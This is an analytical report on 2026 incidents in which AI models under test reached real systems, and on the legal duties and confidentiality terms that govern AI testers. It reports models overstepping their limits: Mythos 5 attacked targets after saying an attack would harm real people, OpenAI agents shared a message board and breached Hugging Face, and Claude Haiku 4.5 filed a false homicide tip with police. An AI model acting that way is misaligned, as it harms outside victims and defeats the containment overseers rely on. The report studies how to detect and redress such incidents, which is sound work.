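OpenAI told Scientific American that the test conditions did not reflect ordinary use, and Anthropic called for stronger shared standards for building test environments. Both points are fair, but the models bear some responsibility too. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the test in simulation for the institute. They found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results.

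The institute has an interest in that conclusion because it shifts some of the blame to the developers. But Anthropic's reruns of the transcripts from Irregular's tests had suggested the same thing, even though Anthropic had the opposite interest. Neither result excuses the tester, and AISI itself now says that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

### The Philadelphia tip: slow to detect or slow to tell?

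The institute took three days to notice what its agents were doing, but Anthropic took far longer to notice a smaller incident in its own work. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a site where the Philadelphia police collect tips about open homicide cases. The model falsely indicated that it might have information about one of the murders. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had set the model to invent example tasks for randomly selected webpages and then carry them out.

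The police knew nothing of this until Anthropic told them. They then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. No detective appears to have spent time on it. The police were still angry, and complained that Anthropic had not informed them for months (Landymore, 2026, *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*).

CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* dates Anthropic's notice to 7 October, 81 days after the tip. Those 81 days include detection delay, the time before the people running a model notice its action, and notification delay, the further time before they tell whoever was affected. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, cites a TechCrunch report that Anthropic discovered the tip more than two months after the model sent it.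 If that is right, detection took at least 62 of the 81 days and notification at most 19.

The same pattern appears in the January break-in, which went unnoticed until August, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

| Incident in 2026 | Detection delay | Notification delay |
|---|---|---|
| The institute's test, July | About 3 days | Up to 7 days |
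| The Philadelphia tip, July | More than 2 months | Less than 3 weeks |
| The break-in by an early Claude Opus 4.6, January | At least 6 months | Less than 6 weeks |

The notification delays are upper limits, because neither organisation has given exact dates for every step. Even so, the two slow cases took so long mainly because nobody had noticed the incident. Anthropic also took about three months to detect the break-ins it found in July, while the first notices took three days.

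The two delays have different causes. A confidentiality agreement, a cautious lawyer or a planned announcement can delay a notice, but none of them stops anyone from reading a log. Anthropic was both developer and tester in Philadelphia, so no contract with an outside evaluator was an obstacle. Stronger protection for outside testers would not have helped the police, because there was no sign that an outside tester had seen the tip.

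By the end of August, Anthropic had scanned recent internal tests of unreleased models for sandbox escapes and faulty settings, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It had also deployed a classifier that blocks a model if it tries to break out or unexpectedly gets internet access. Neither measure was designed to catch a false tip. Claude Haiku 4.5 had not broken out of anything, since its task was to use real webpages and submitting a form is a normal way to use a webpage.

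Anthropic's delay in notifying the Philadelphia police still deserves criticism. It told them two days before it published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), a report covering several such cases. The timing suggests that the company may have scheduled its notices around the report. A false tip needs correcting before a detective acts on it, and a short message would have been enough. In its defence, Anthropic was handling several cases at once, some involving federal agencies, and may have wanted to establish the facts before contacting anyone. It judged the real-world impact minimal, and in Philadelphia that seems to have been correct. But it could not have known how the police had handled the tip without asking them.

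Anthropic did not name the affected organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, but the Philadelphia police chose to speak publicly. It is sensible for the company to keep the name private and let the harmed party decide whether to reveal it.

A rule requiring testers to notify people within a fixed time of discovering an incident would shorten only the delay between discovery and notification. In Philadelphia, it could have saved at most 19 days, so testers would also need a deadline for reviewing logs.

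### Can private testers follow the institute's example?

Most of what the institute did well required no government powers. A private firm can watch its network traffic, stop a test within an hour, read its logs and report malicious accounts to GitHub. Private testers can also use live monitoring, which the institute lacked. The institute published no faster than Anthropic, which also went public about a week after finding its first cases. The institute's clearest advantage was detecting the problem in days.

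The institute was also free to name the developers, which a contracted evaluator may not be. But that freedom was limited, because the institute needs developers' cooperation to test models with the safeguards off. Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, calls it a watchdog, but the institute writes in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (AISI, 2026) that it works in partnership with industry and is not seeking to impose requirements on developers. Naming Anthropic was easier after 30 July, because the company had by then itself disclosed attacks by Mythos 5.

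The institute's candour does not seem to have ended that cooperation, since Anthropic published its own study of the incident alongside the institute's on 23 October. That is mildly encouraging for private testers who fear they will lose access if they report openly. But a developer has more to lose from falling out with a government than with a small testing firm, so the same candour could be riskier for the testing firm.

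Private testers also face risks that a public body can withstand more easily. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident and resumed most of its testing only around 1 October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). By then it had tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designs tests, with help from the NCSC. A company that sells results within 48 to 72 hours would struggle to survive a two-month pause if its competitors kept working. A firm that reported its own agents' attacks might also provide evidence against itself under British computer-misuse law and lose the GitHub accounts it needed for other work.

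The institute also had something to gain from publishing. Its purpose is to discover dangerous behaviour in models, so it could present the incident as both a discovery and a mistake, as its post does. A commercial tester sells reliability, so an incident mostly counts against it. Government bodies have their own reasons to stay silent, such as avoiding embarrassment to ministers. The institute declined Scientific American's interview requests, and the government did not make its staff available. When it published, the institute said it intended to have METR review the incident independently. This is a useful safeguard because until then the institute had both run the test and been the main judge of how much harm it had done.

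A private tester could therefore adopt the institute's monitoring, containment and warnings to victims, provided its contract lets it warn them without waiting for the developer. It would find it harder to publish an account that names the developer. The institute could do that within a week partly because it did not have to sell its next test to the companies it named.

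## What the law gives people harmed by a test

Anthropic, Irregular and the UK institute all say they made sure the outsiders affected by their tests knew. The law may not have required them to. Under the common law, the judge-made law of England, the United States and most of the Commonwealth, a bystander has no general duty to rescue or warn anyone. A strong swimmer who watches a stranger drown ten metres away is not liable to the stranger's family.

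### When silence becomes unlawful

One exception covers people whose conduct created the danger. A lorry driver whose load falls onto a dark road must take reasonable care to clear it or warn other drivers, even if the driver was not at fault. The American Law Institute, a body of judges and scholars that summarises US case law, states this rule in section 39 of its *Restatement (Third) of Torts*.

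A tester whose model has escaped is in much the same position as the driver, because the tester created the danger by running the test. But the Institute's rule applies to physical harm, meaning injury to people or damage to land and tangible things. Copying a folder of client records causes neither, so the bookkeeper from the first example would need a judge to extend the rule.

The other main exception depends on a special relationship, such as the one between a school and its pupils. The best-known case is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a patient at a university hospital in Berkeley, told his psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman the psychologist could identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. They released him because he seemed rational, and nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents.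 Poddar killed her two months later.

Her parents sued, and in 1976 the California Supreme Court ruled that a therapist who knows, or by professional standards should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim, which sometimes means warning them. The defendants argued that therapy depends on confidentiality. The majority agreed that confidentiality mattered, but held that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins." Justice William Clark dissented, predicting that patients would stop confiding in therapists and that more violence would follow. People who fear that a duty to warn would discourage AI testing make much the same argument.

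*Tarasoff* is a poor analogy for the tester's duty. The psychologist had not made Poddar dangerous, so the judges needed the therapist-patient relationship to justify imposing a duty. A tester that set the model running can be responsible for what follows without such a relationship, and the law doesn't recognise one with a model.

*Tarasoff* is more useful on confidentiality. Courts can refuse to enforce a contract term that offends public policy, and a term forbidding a legally required warning would be an obvious candidate. But the court in *Tarasoff* put warning above confidentiality because a life was at stake. A judge might not set aside a contract over some copied invoices, so a cautious tester would want the contract itself to permit warnings.

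Neither exception helps much when the tester sees harm that it did not cause. An embedded evaluator who reads in a developer's files that somebody is using a released chatbot to stalk a woman is probably a bystander under the law, though the developer may not be. A woman suing OpenAI as Jane Doe asks the court in her *Complaint* (2026) to make the company warn people whom its own records identify as targets. If she wins, developers will have a new duty that outside testers will not automatically share.

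### A hacked shop sues for negligence

Suppose a tester runs 5,000 hacking exercises on a new model and leaves open an internet connection that should have been closed. The model finds a small online shop with the same name as the exercise's fictional target, copies the customer database and deletes some orders. The shop pays investigators $30,000, spends $10,000 rebuilding the orders and loses $20,000 in sales while its site is down.

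According to Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*, civil suits over such break-ins would most likely rest on negligence. The shop would have to prove duty, breach, causation and a kind of loss the law compensates.

Duty should be the easiest element to prove against the tester. People ordinarily owe reasonable care to anyone their activity foreseeably endangers, and a firm that tells a model to attack a named company can foresee that the model may find a real company with that name. The tester's contract with the developer does not reduce the tester's duty to the shop, which did not sign it.

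The developer could answer that it hired an independent contractor, and a company is not normally liable for its contractor's carelessness. The shop could respond by suing over the developer's own conduct, since the developer switched off the safeguards and may have told the model, without checking, that there was no internet access. American courts also make an exception to the contractor rule for work that is unusually dangerous without special precautions, and this test fits that description fairly well.

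To prove breach, the shop must show that the defendant took less care than a reasonable tester or developer would have. American judges sometimes use a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A defendant is careless if the burden of a precaution, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

B < P × L

Irregular put the rate of its incidents at fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. At that upper limit, 5,000 runs would produce half a break-in on average, for an expected loss of $30,000 at $60,000 per break-in. Even at a tenth of that rate, the expected loss would be $3,000. Blocking the connection might take an engineer an hour or two, so a tester that forgot to do it would have little defence.

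A tester that left the connection open on purpose, to make the exercise realistic, has a better defense, because closing it would have made the result less informative. The shop would have to point to a less burdensome precaution, such as live monitoring or a list of permitted addresses. The tester could also argue that nobody knew the rate of such incidents before July 2026, but that argument weakens as more incidents are disclosed and new ones become easier to foresee.

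There is also no agreed standard for judging a tester's conduct. Robinson (2026), who runs the legal-technology publication ComplexDiscovery, describes restricted internet access and continuous monitoring as recognised practice but not yet a settled legal standard of care. A court would probably hear expert evidence on what careful testers do. A claimant's expert could cite the UK institute's admission that it already used fine-grained network controls in its other evaluations.

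Causation looks simple, because the model could not have reached the shop without the open connection. Defendants in other cases sometimes escape liability by showing that someone else's independent choice, such as a burglar's, led to the harm. Since 1 January 2026, section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from making a similar argument, that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that their conduct did not lead to the injury or that others share the blame. For example, if a jury found the shop 20% at fault for protecting its database with an obvious password, a $60,000 award would fall to $48,000.

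The shop will have difficulty proving which model broke in, and if nobody warns it, it will not know whom to sue. Lowenstein Sandler points out that in the Hugging Face and Anthropic cases, the party that caused the incident held the main evidence.

Loss is the weakest element of the shop's claim, because the shop could prove that the tester was careless and still recover very little. Negligence law mainly protects people and property, and in both England and the United States a claimant who has lost only money usually cannot recover it. The shop may therefore not recover the $30,000 for investigators or the $20,000 in lost sales. It has a better chance of recovering the $10,000 for rebuilding orders if the judge treats deleted data as damaged property, but courts disagree about that. The rule has exceptions, and in 2018 the Pennsylvania Supreme Court let employees sue their employer, the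 medical group UPMC, after criminals stole their data from its systems. But those employees had given UPMC their data as a condition of working there, while the shop had never dealt with the tester.

### Whose intention counts when software breaks in?

The shop could recover more of its losses under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking. The CFAA is a criminal statute, but victims can also sue under it, usually if their losses reach $5,000 within a year. Those losses can include the cost of investigating a break-in and restoring data, as well as revenue lost while a service is down, so all $60,000 could count. The shop would have two years to sue from the break-in or from when it discovered the damage.

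Intent is the obstacle to liability. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), lawyers at Ballard Spahr, write that the main offences include intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and either obtaining information or, under section 1030(a)(5)(B), recklessly causing damage. They argue that a company could plausibly be liable under section 1030(a)(5)(B) if it disables a model's safeguards but leaves it some connection to outside networks.

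Their argument works better for the damage than for the access, because recklessness is enough for the damage but the access must be intentional. An engineer who believes that every target is a practice machine has been careless about reaching the shop, and may have been reckless, but did not intend to enter it.

Cohen and colleagues rely partly on *United States v. Morris*. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself between computers and disabled many of them. The appeal court upheld his conviction in 1991 although he had not meant to cause the damage. He had, however, meant the program to enter other people's computers. Cohen and colleagues also cite a 2021 ruling that let a driver's claim against Porsche proceed after a remote software update damaged the car's system. Porsche had deliberately sent the update to that car, so neither defendant was mistaken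 about whose machine the software would reach.

A claimant might instead try to attribute the model's intention to the company. In several of Irregular's tests, models wrote that a target was real and carried on, and an employee who did this at work could expose an employer to liability. But a model is not an employee or a legal person, and no court has decided how to measure intent when an AI system caused the intrusion. The closest recent ruling favours developers: on 5 August 2026, a US appeals court found that Amazon was unlikely to succeed in its CFAA claim against Perplexity, whose agents had covertly entered Amazon customers' accounts. However, those agents were acting for human users, so the decision may not extend to a model that chose a victim without human direction.

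The more promising argument is about what people at the company knew. American courts treat someone who deliberately avoids learning a fact as if they knew it, a doctrine called wilful blindness. A tester that sees signs of an escape and lets the run continue faces much more legal risk than one that discovers the escape months later. Shutting down a test within an hour, as the UK institute did, therefore protects the tester as well as strangers the test could harm. Unfortunately, the doctrine also partly protects a tester that never looks, if its failure to look was merely careless.

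A claimant cannot avoid the problem of intent by suing the developer for building an unsafe model, because Congress excluded claims for negligent software design from the CFAA's civil remedy. Prosecutors may decline to charge good-faith researchers, but in June 2026 President Trump ordered the Attorney General to prioritise cases in which people use AI to break into computers. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record why they removed a safeguard, what containment they relied on and who approved the decision. A company can use that record to rebut an accusation of recklessness. The record can also prove that the company understood the danger, so it helps most if the containment was good.

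Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 is no easier for a victim to use. Under section 1, a person commits an offence by causing a computer to perform a function with intent to gain access to programs or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. The intent need not be directed at any particular computer, so the section can apply when a model chooses its own targets. But an engineer who thinks the model is attacking a practice network doesn't know that any access is unauthorised. Section 3 covers reckless damage to the operation of a computer, but it also requires the defendant to know that the act is unauthorised.

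The British Act also has no equivalent of the CFAA's civil claim, so a British shop would have to rely mainly on negligence. Its customers could seek compensation under data-protection law if the tester or developer had unlawfully handled their personal information.

Reform would probably not change this. British security researchers have campaigned for years for a defence to the 1990 Act, because they can commit the basic offence while looking for flaws in the public interest. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at a statutory defence for experts who find and report vulnerabilities. Such a defence could protect a tester who deliberately probes a live system under agreed rules. It would not help a shop whose systems a model entered by accident, and the tester in that case would often not need it, because they would lack the guilty knowledge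 the offence requires.

### Notices, indemnities and logs

Breach-notification laws mostly place the duty to warn on the organisation that suffered the breach. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and its British counterpart, an organisation that controls personal data must report a breach to the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk to those people is high, it must tell them too. Every US state requires businesses to notify people about certain breaches of their personal information.

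In the example, these duties would fall on the shop, which doesn't know about the break-in. The 72 hours begin only when the shop learns of it, perhaps when the tester calls months later. If the model took only a server password, many of these laws would require nothing, because the password is not a customer's personal information.

The tester may have its own duties if its logs now contain the shop's customer records. European regulators could argue that the tester is responsible for those copies under data-protection law because it decides what happens to them. It might then have to tell the customers that it holds their data. This argument is untested, and it would be an indirect way to get the tester to notify the shop.

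Companies can also settle some of these questions by contract, for example through an indemnity, which is a promise to cover another party's losses. If the tester had indemnified the developer up to $50,000 and the developer paid the shop $60,000, the developer could recover $50,000 from the tester. If the developer instead indemnified the tester, a small firm could test a dangerous model without risking bankruptcy. But the firm would have less financial reason to be careful, so the developer might exclude gross negligence or make the firm pay the first part of any loss.

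An indemnity determines who finally bears the cost but does not limit the shop's right to sue either company. Lowenstein Sandler suggests that businesses ask their AI suppliers and testing vendors for a contract clause requiring notice of incidents that reach the business. A large company might obtain such a clause, but a shop that has never heard of the tester cannot, so the developer is the obvious party to require, in its contract with the tester, that outsiders be warned promptly.

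All of these claims depend on logs. In US federal courts, a party that reasonably expects litigation must preserve relevant evidence. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can order remedies if a party loses electronic records because it failed to take reasonable steps to preserve them, the records can't be replaced, and the loss harms the other side's case. The harshest penalties, such as telling the jury to presume that the lost records were unfavourable to the party that lost them, require proof that the party meant to deprive its opponent of them.

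A tester that finds a break-in in its logs should usually expect litigation from that moment. Keeping the logs as evidence can conflict with a confidentiality agreement that requires the tester to return or destroy the developer's material when the work ends, and with the shop's wish that nobody keep its customers' records. Keeping a sealed copy for legal claims, not for research, would satisfy most of these interests.

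In a letter to Anthropic, the Democratic congressman Greg Casar (2026) complained that the company had not released its logs. He asked again whether anyone had collected network logs from the test environments and who was responsible for reviewing them. Anthropic had not answered this in its reply of 24 August. Victims have less evidence if nobody kept network logs, and a stronger case for negligence if someone kept them but nobody read them.

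### Claims and investigations since July 2026

The best-documented lawsuit over the 2026 break-ins concerns OpenAI's own test, and the victim, Hugging Face, did not bring it. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit law group, sued OpenAI over the attack in a California state court on 29 September. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that LASST alleges OpenAI's staff caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness."

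The dates in the complaint give that allegation some support. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports LASST's claim that the agents had reached the internet by 26 May. OpenAI took a compromised piece of software offline on 5 July and resumed testing on 7 July, and the agents attacked Hugging Face on 10 and 11 July. OpenAI's position is much worse than that of a tester that found out afterwards if its people understood in early July what the agents had been doing, but not if they saw only a malfunctioning server.

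California's computer-crime law lets the owner of a hacked system sue, but the system in this case belongs to Hugging Face, not LASST. LASST therefore relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, under which it must show that it lost money or property itself. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators and the public. In 2023 the California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association that had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy, so LASST's claim has some chance of success. Private claimants cannot win damages under the Unfair Competition Law, and LASST is asking for an injunction. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit."

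Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, has said he has no plans to sue. He instead asked OpenAI to release the agents' traces (records of what they did) and to commit $100 million, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, says there are "structural reasons" for Hugging Face not suing. A company that hosts AI models may not want a long legal fight with one of the largest developers, and smaller victims may not want one either.

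State officials have acted against OpenAI too. On 3 August the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other attorneys general told it to preserve its records, warned of court sanctions if it did not, and asked it to stop the type of hacking evaluation involved. On 20 August the Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) demanded, among other things, documents sufficient to show all the damage anyone suffered from the July intrusion. Those documents could eventually help victims who lack evidence of their own.

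The subpoena also asks OpenAI to identify every employee, officer and agent who ever raised a safety concern about any model test. Those warnings could prove that the company foresaw the danger. But staff who expect a state official to read their names may put fewer warnings in writing. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* notes that the investigation relies on consumer-protection law and cites no data-breach or privacy statute, which is consistent with the limited reach of such statutes here.

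The European Commission's AI Office has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the Hugging Face attack and the break-ins from Irregular's tests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising a Euronews report, says the Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and that lawyers dispute whether the EU's AI Act applies. By 6 December the Commission was assessing the replies. Formal investigations could begin that month and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). These fines would not compensate anyone the developers harmed.

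There appears to be no public lawsuit against Irregular, and no public settlement with any organisation whose systems a model entered during its tests. Some victims may have settled privately, and others may have decided that a few hundred rows of data were not worth a lawsuit in which they would have to identify themselves.

### Would strict liability make testers more careful?

Under strict liability, the shop could recover its loss from the tester by showing that the test caused it, without proving carelessness. Courts already apply this rule to a few unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives, but they would probably not extend it to Irregular's kind of accident. In American law, the activity must remain highly dangerous even when people take reasonable care, and closing the internet connection would have removed most of the danger. A legislature would have to create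 the rule for such accidents.

Supporters of strict liability can point to the shop's difficulties with evidence. When the tester holds the logs, a victim may be unable to prove negligence that did occur, and a tester that expects this has less reason to spend money on precautions. The legal economist Steven Shavell identified another advantage in 1980. Negligence law gives people a reason to take care, but strict liability also gives them a reason to consider how much of an activity to do. A tester that had to pay for every accident would consider whether the last thousand runs of a hacking test were worth the risk, or whether a test needed the live internet.

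The reply is that testers would pay for all the harm while receiving only a small part of the benefit. If a firm finds that a model can break into hospitals, the public gains far more than the firm's fee. But one malicious package in a public software library could run on thousands of machines, rather than the 15 that Mythos 5 reached. A small firm could not pay for that much harm, and insurers have little history to use in setting premiums. Some firms would give up dangerous tests, leaving them to larger rivals or to the developers.

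The reply is persuasive about small testers, but it also exposes a weakness in the incentive that liability gives them to be careful. A firm with $1 million in assets cannot lose more than $1 million, so the threat of a $50 million judgment makes it no more careful than the threat of a $1 million one. Developers can pay much more. A better rule would make the developer strictly liable to third parties harmed by any test it commissions or runs itself, and leave the tester liable only for negligence. Because the developer would pay in either case, it could not avoid liability by moving tests in-house. But it would have a reason to demand more control over how outside testers work, which could make them less independent.

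Strict liability could also discourage people from looking for accidents, since the responsible company pays nothing for a break-in that no one discovers. Lawmakers could counter this by reducing damages for a company that finds a break-in itself and promptly warns the victim, and increasing them for one that waits for the victim to find out.

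## METR inside OpenAI and Anthropic: what confidentiality terms allow

A court might not excuse a tester that broke a confidentiality agreement to warn someone about copied invoices, so a cautious tester needs the agreement itself to permit such warnings. Outsiders rarely see these agreements. Irregular's and METR's are private, but recent reports from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, describe the main terms it worked under at OpenAI and Anthropic.

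### What each clause does

Suppose the firm that let a model into the bookkeeper's server is negotiating its next contract. The two sides first have to define confidential information. A broad definition covers everything the firm learns during the work, including what the model did on other people's machines. A narrower one might cover only the model's design, training and unreleased abilities, leaving the firm free to warn the bookkeeper.

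Testers also restrict information among their own staff. METR (2026) wrote in February that it sorts information into six confidentiality levels. The most restricted level includes facts about unreleased models, such as what they can do and which developer METR is working with. Only the researchers directly involved may know these facts, and they refer to the model by a codename. This reduces leaks but probably also leaves a researcher who sees something alarming with fewer colleagues to consult.

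An advance-review clause gives the developer a copy of the report before publication so that it can correct mistakes, such as a passage that confuses a copy of a database with the live one. Advance review usually comes with a right to redact. If that right covers any non-public information rather than only trade secrets, the developer can remove almost all the evidence instead of a few paragraphs, because almost everything an evaluator sees inside a company is non-public.

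A contract can let the developer delay a tester's report or block it entirely. If the developer has 30 days to review the report and can then ask for another 90, the public may first read about a break-in four months after the tester described it. A contract that requires the developer's written consent to publish creates a veto, even if it never uses that word, because the developer can block the report by not replying.

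A developer can influence a report through payment and access even if it has no right to control the text. A tester whose final payment depends on the developer accepting the report has a reason to write one the developer will like. If the developer can end access at any time, a tester that publishes findings it is entitled to publish may still lose the chance to test the next model. The duty of confidentiality usually outlasts the access, so the tester still can't talk freely about what it saw.

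### From secret pilots to published terms

METR has said that it did its early work with developers under non-disclosure agreements. It described its tests of GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots, said it had lacked the access a proper evaluation needs, and asked people not to call them audits. It wanted to correct a belief that it officially oversaw the major developers and that it would tell the public if it found anything really worrying.

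By October 2025, METR had more access and could disclose more. Anthropic gave it internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees for a review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk, the risk that a model might secretly undermine its developer's work. METR concluded that Anthropic's redactions to the public report were justified on balance. In March 2026, METR read the unredacted version of a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 and assessed Anthropic's redactions against four criteria (METR, 2026). This gave readers of the public report an outside reviewer's opinion of the redactions, though they could not see the removed text themselves.

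Also in March, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the first embedded assessment of a leading developer's internal systems. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, later ran a three-week exercise of the same kind at OpenAI, according to METR's *Updates*.

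For its Frontier Risk Report, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies could then approve non-public evidence for release, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. Needing approval is worse for a tester than facing a redaction right, because if a company doesn't respond, the evidence is left out rather than included.

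### Six days at OpenAI

The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were looking for answers to a hacking test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and disclosed it about a week before OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible.

OpenAI invited two METR employees and a Redwood researcher to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, say that they planned to spend two days on OpenAI's premises, starting on the evening of 29 July. After they raised questions about the data and noted gaps in it, OpenAI invited them back twice, bringing the total to six days. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free credits for running OpenAI's models. They found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had shared a message board,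 and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

The inquiry's scope limited what the public could learn. OpenAI restricted the investigation to 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts the team read dated from 7 July or later. The lawsuit by the nonprofit LASST alleges that OpenAI's agents had already reached the internet by 26 May, a month before this period. The scope also excluded earlier incidents during training and a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. Charnock and colleagues add that the investigators could not question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data.

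OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies were also out of scope, so the team was not asked to check whether OpenAI had warned everyone affected. OpenAI said that, beyond Hugging Face, its models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more accounts during other tests. It said it would continue to notify the services' owners directly. It was also working with the security company CrowdStrike to establish the effect on third parties. METR could not confirm in its report whether this effort was thorough.

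OpenAI agreed from the start that the team could describe the scope and main terms of the work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. The team's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 verbatim extracts from the models' reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, citing intellectual property, so the team paraphrased others. The public version opens with a redaction statement, which says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report notes.

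Readers cannot check a redaction statement, but it helps them distinguish a report that has lost some wording from one that has lost its main evidence, and a tester caught giving a false one would damage its own reputation. The statement does not show what the tester chose to soften. Wijk and colleagues say that they changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They also admit that their awareness of the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders to investigate affected their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. METR had made a similar admission about its Frontier Risk Report, so the pressure does not come from OpenAI alone.

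### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. EconoTimes reported that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic cannot veto METR's risk assessments, but it can require redactions that it describes as narrow. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says that METR's assessment of Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR employees. METR studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research, using about fifteen staff interviews and internal data. It took no payment but used free tokens, mostly to analyse data. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about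 twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

The public had to take much of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on trust. METR wrote in the summary that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

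According to METR, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which is hard to reconcile with a promise of narrow redactions. Anthropic may have used that right on only a few commercially valuable subjects that happened to contain most of the evidence. The study may also have started under older terms than the ones Anthropic announced in October. Either way, the wording of the right gave METR little protection against losing its best evidence.

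METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted information and whether important findings depended on that information. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. However, some redactions were difficult to describe without revealing the redacted information.

Reading the private documents allowed METR to correct a misleading impression. Anthropic had told the public in August that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the overall figure exceeded two. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested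 that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The difference mattered because Anthropic used a warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. A tester subject to a publication veto might not have been able to publish that second finding.

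On 27 November the House of Commons committee that covers business and science wrote to Anthropic to ask for the full report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, Pip White (2026), refused on 4 December in a letter titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White called the omitted material highly commercially sensitive, but accepted that withholding it made it "hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied the same day in a letter with the same title. Byrne accepted that there was a case for keeping the material from the public, but not from a committee reading it in confidence, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

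Byrne has the better argument. Anthropic says rivals could use the information, but a confidential copy would not give it to them unless somebody leaked it. That could happen, and Anthropic may also worry that legislators elsewhere will ask for copies, but it could still let a few members or a security-cleared adviser read the report at its London office. METR presumably cannot hand over its own copy, because the redaction right would mean little if it could.

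### What OpenAI offered in November

OpenAI made agreements in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and deciding when to publish. The evaluators publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

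Apollo's terms are in one respect better for a tester than those METR described in its reports on OpenAI and Anthropic. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo as saying that OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not do so simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

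| | METR at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period in 2026 | Six days in July and August | About eleven weeks from August | Four months planned from November |
| Subject | The Hugging Face break-in | How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers |
| What the developer may redact | Any non-public information except the scope and main terms | Any non-public information | Confidential information, but not simply because it is unfavourable |
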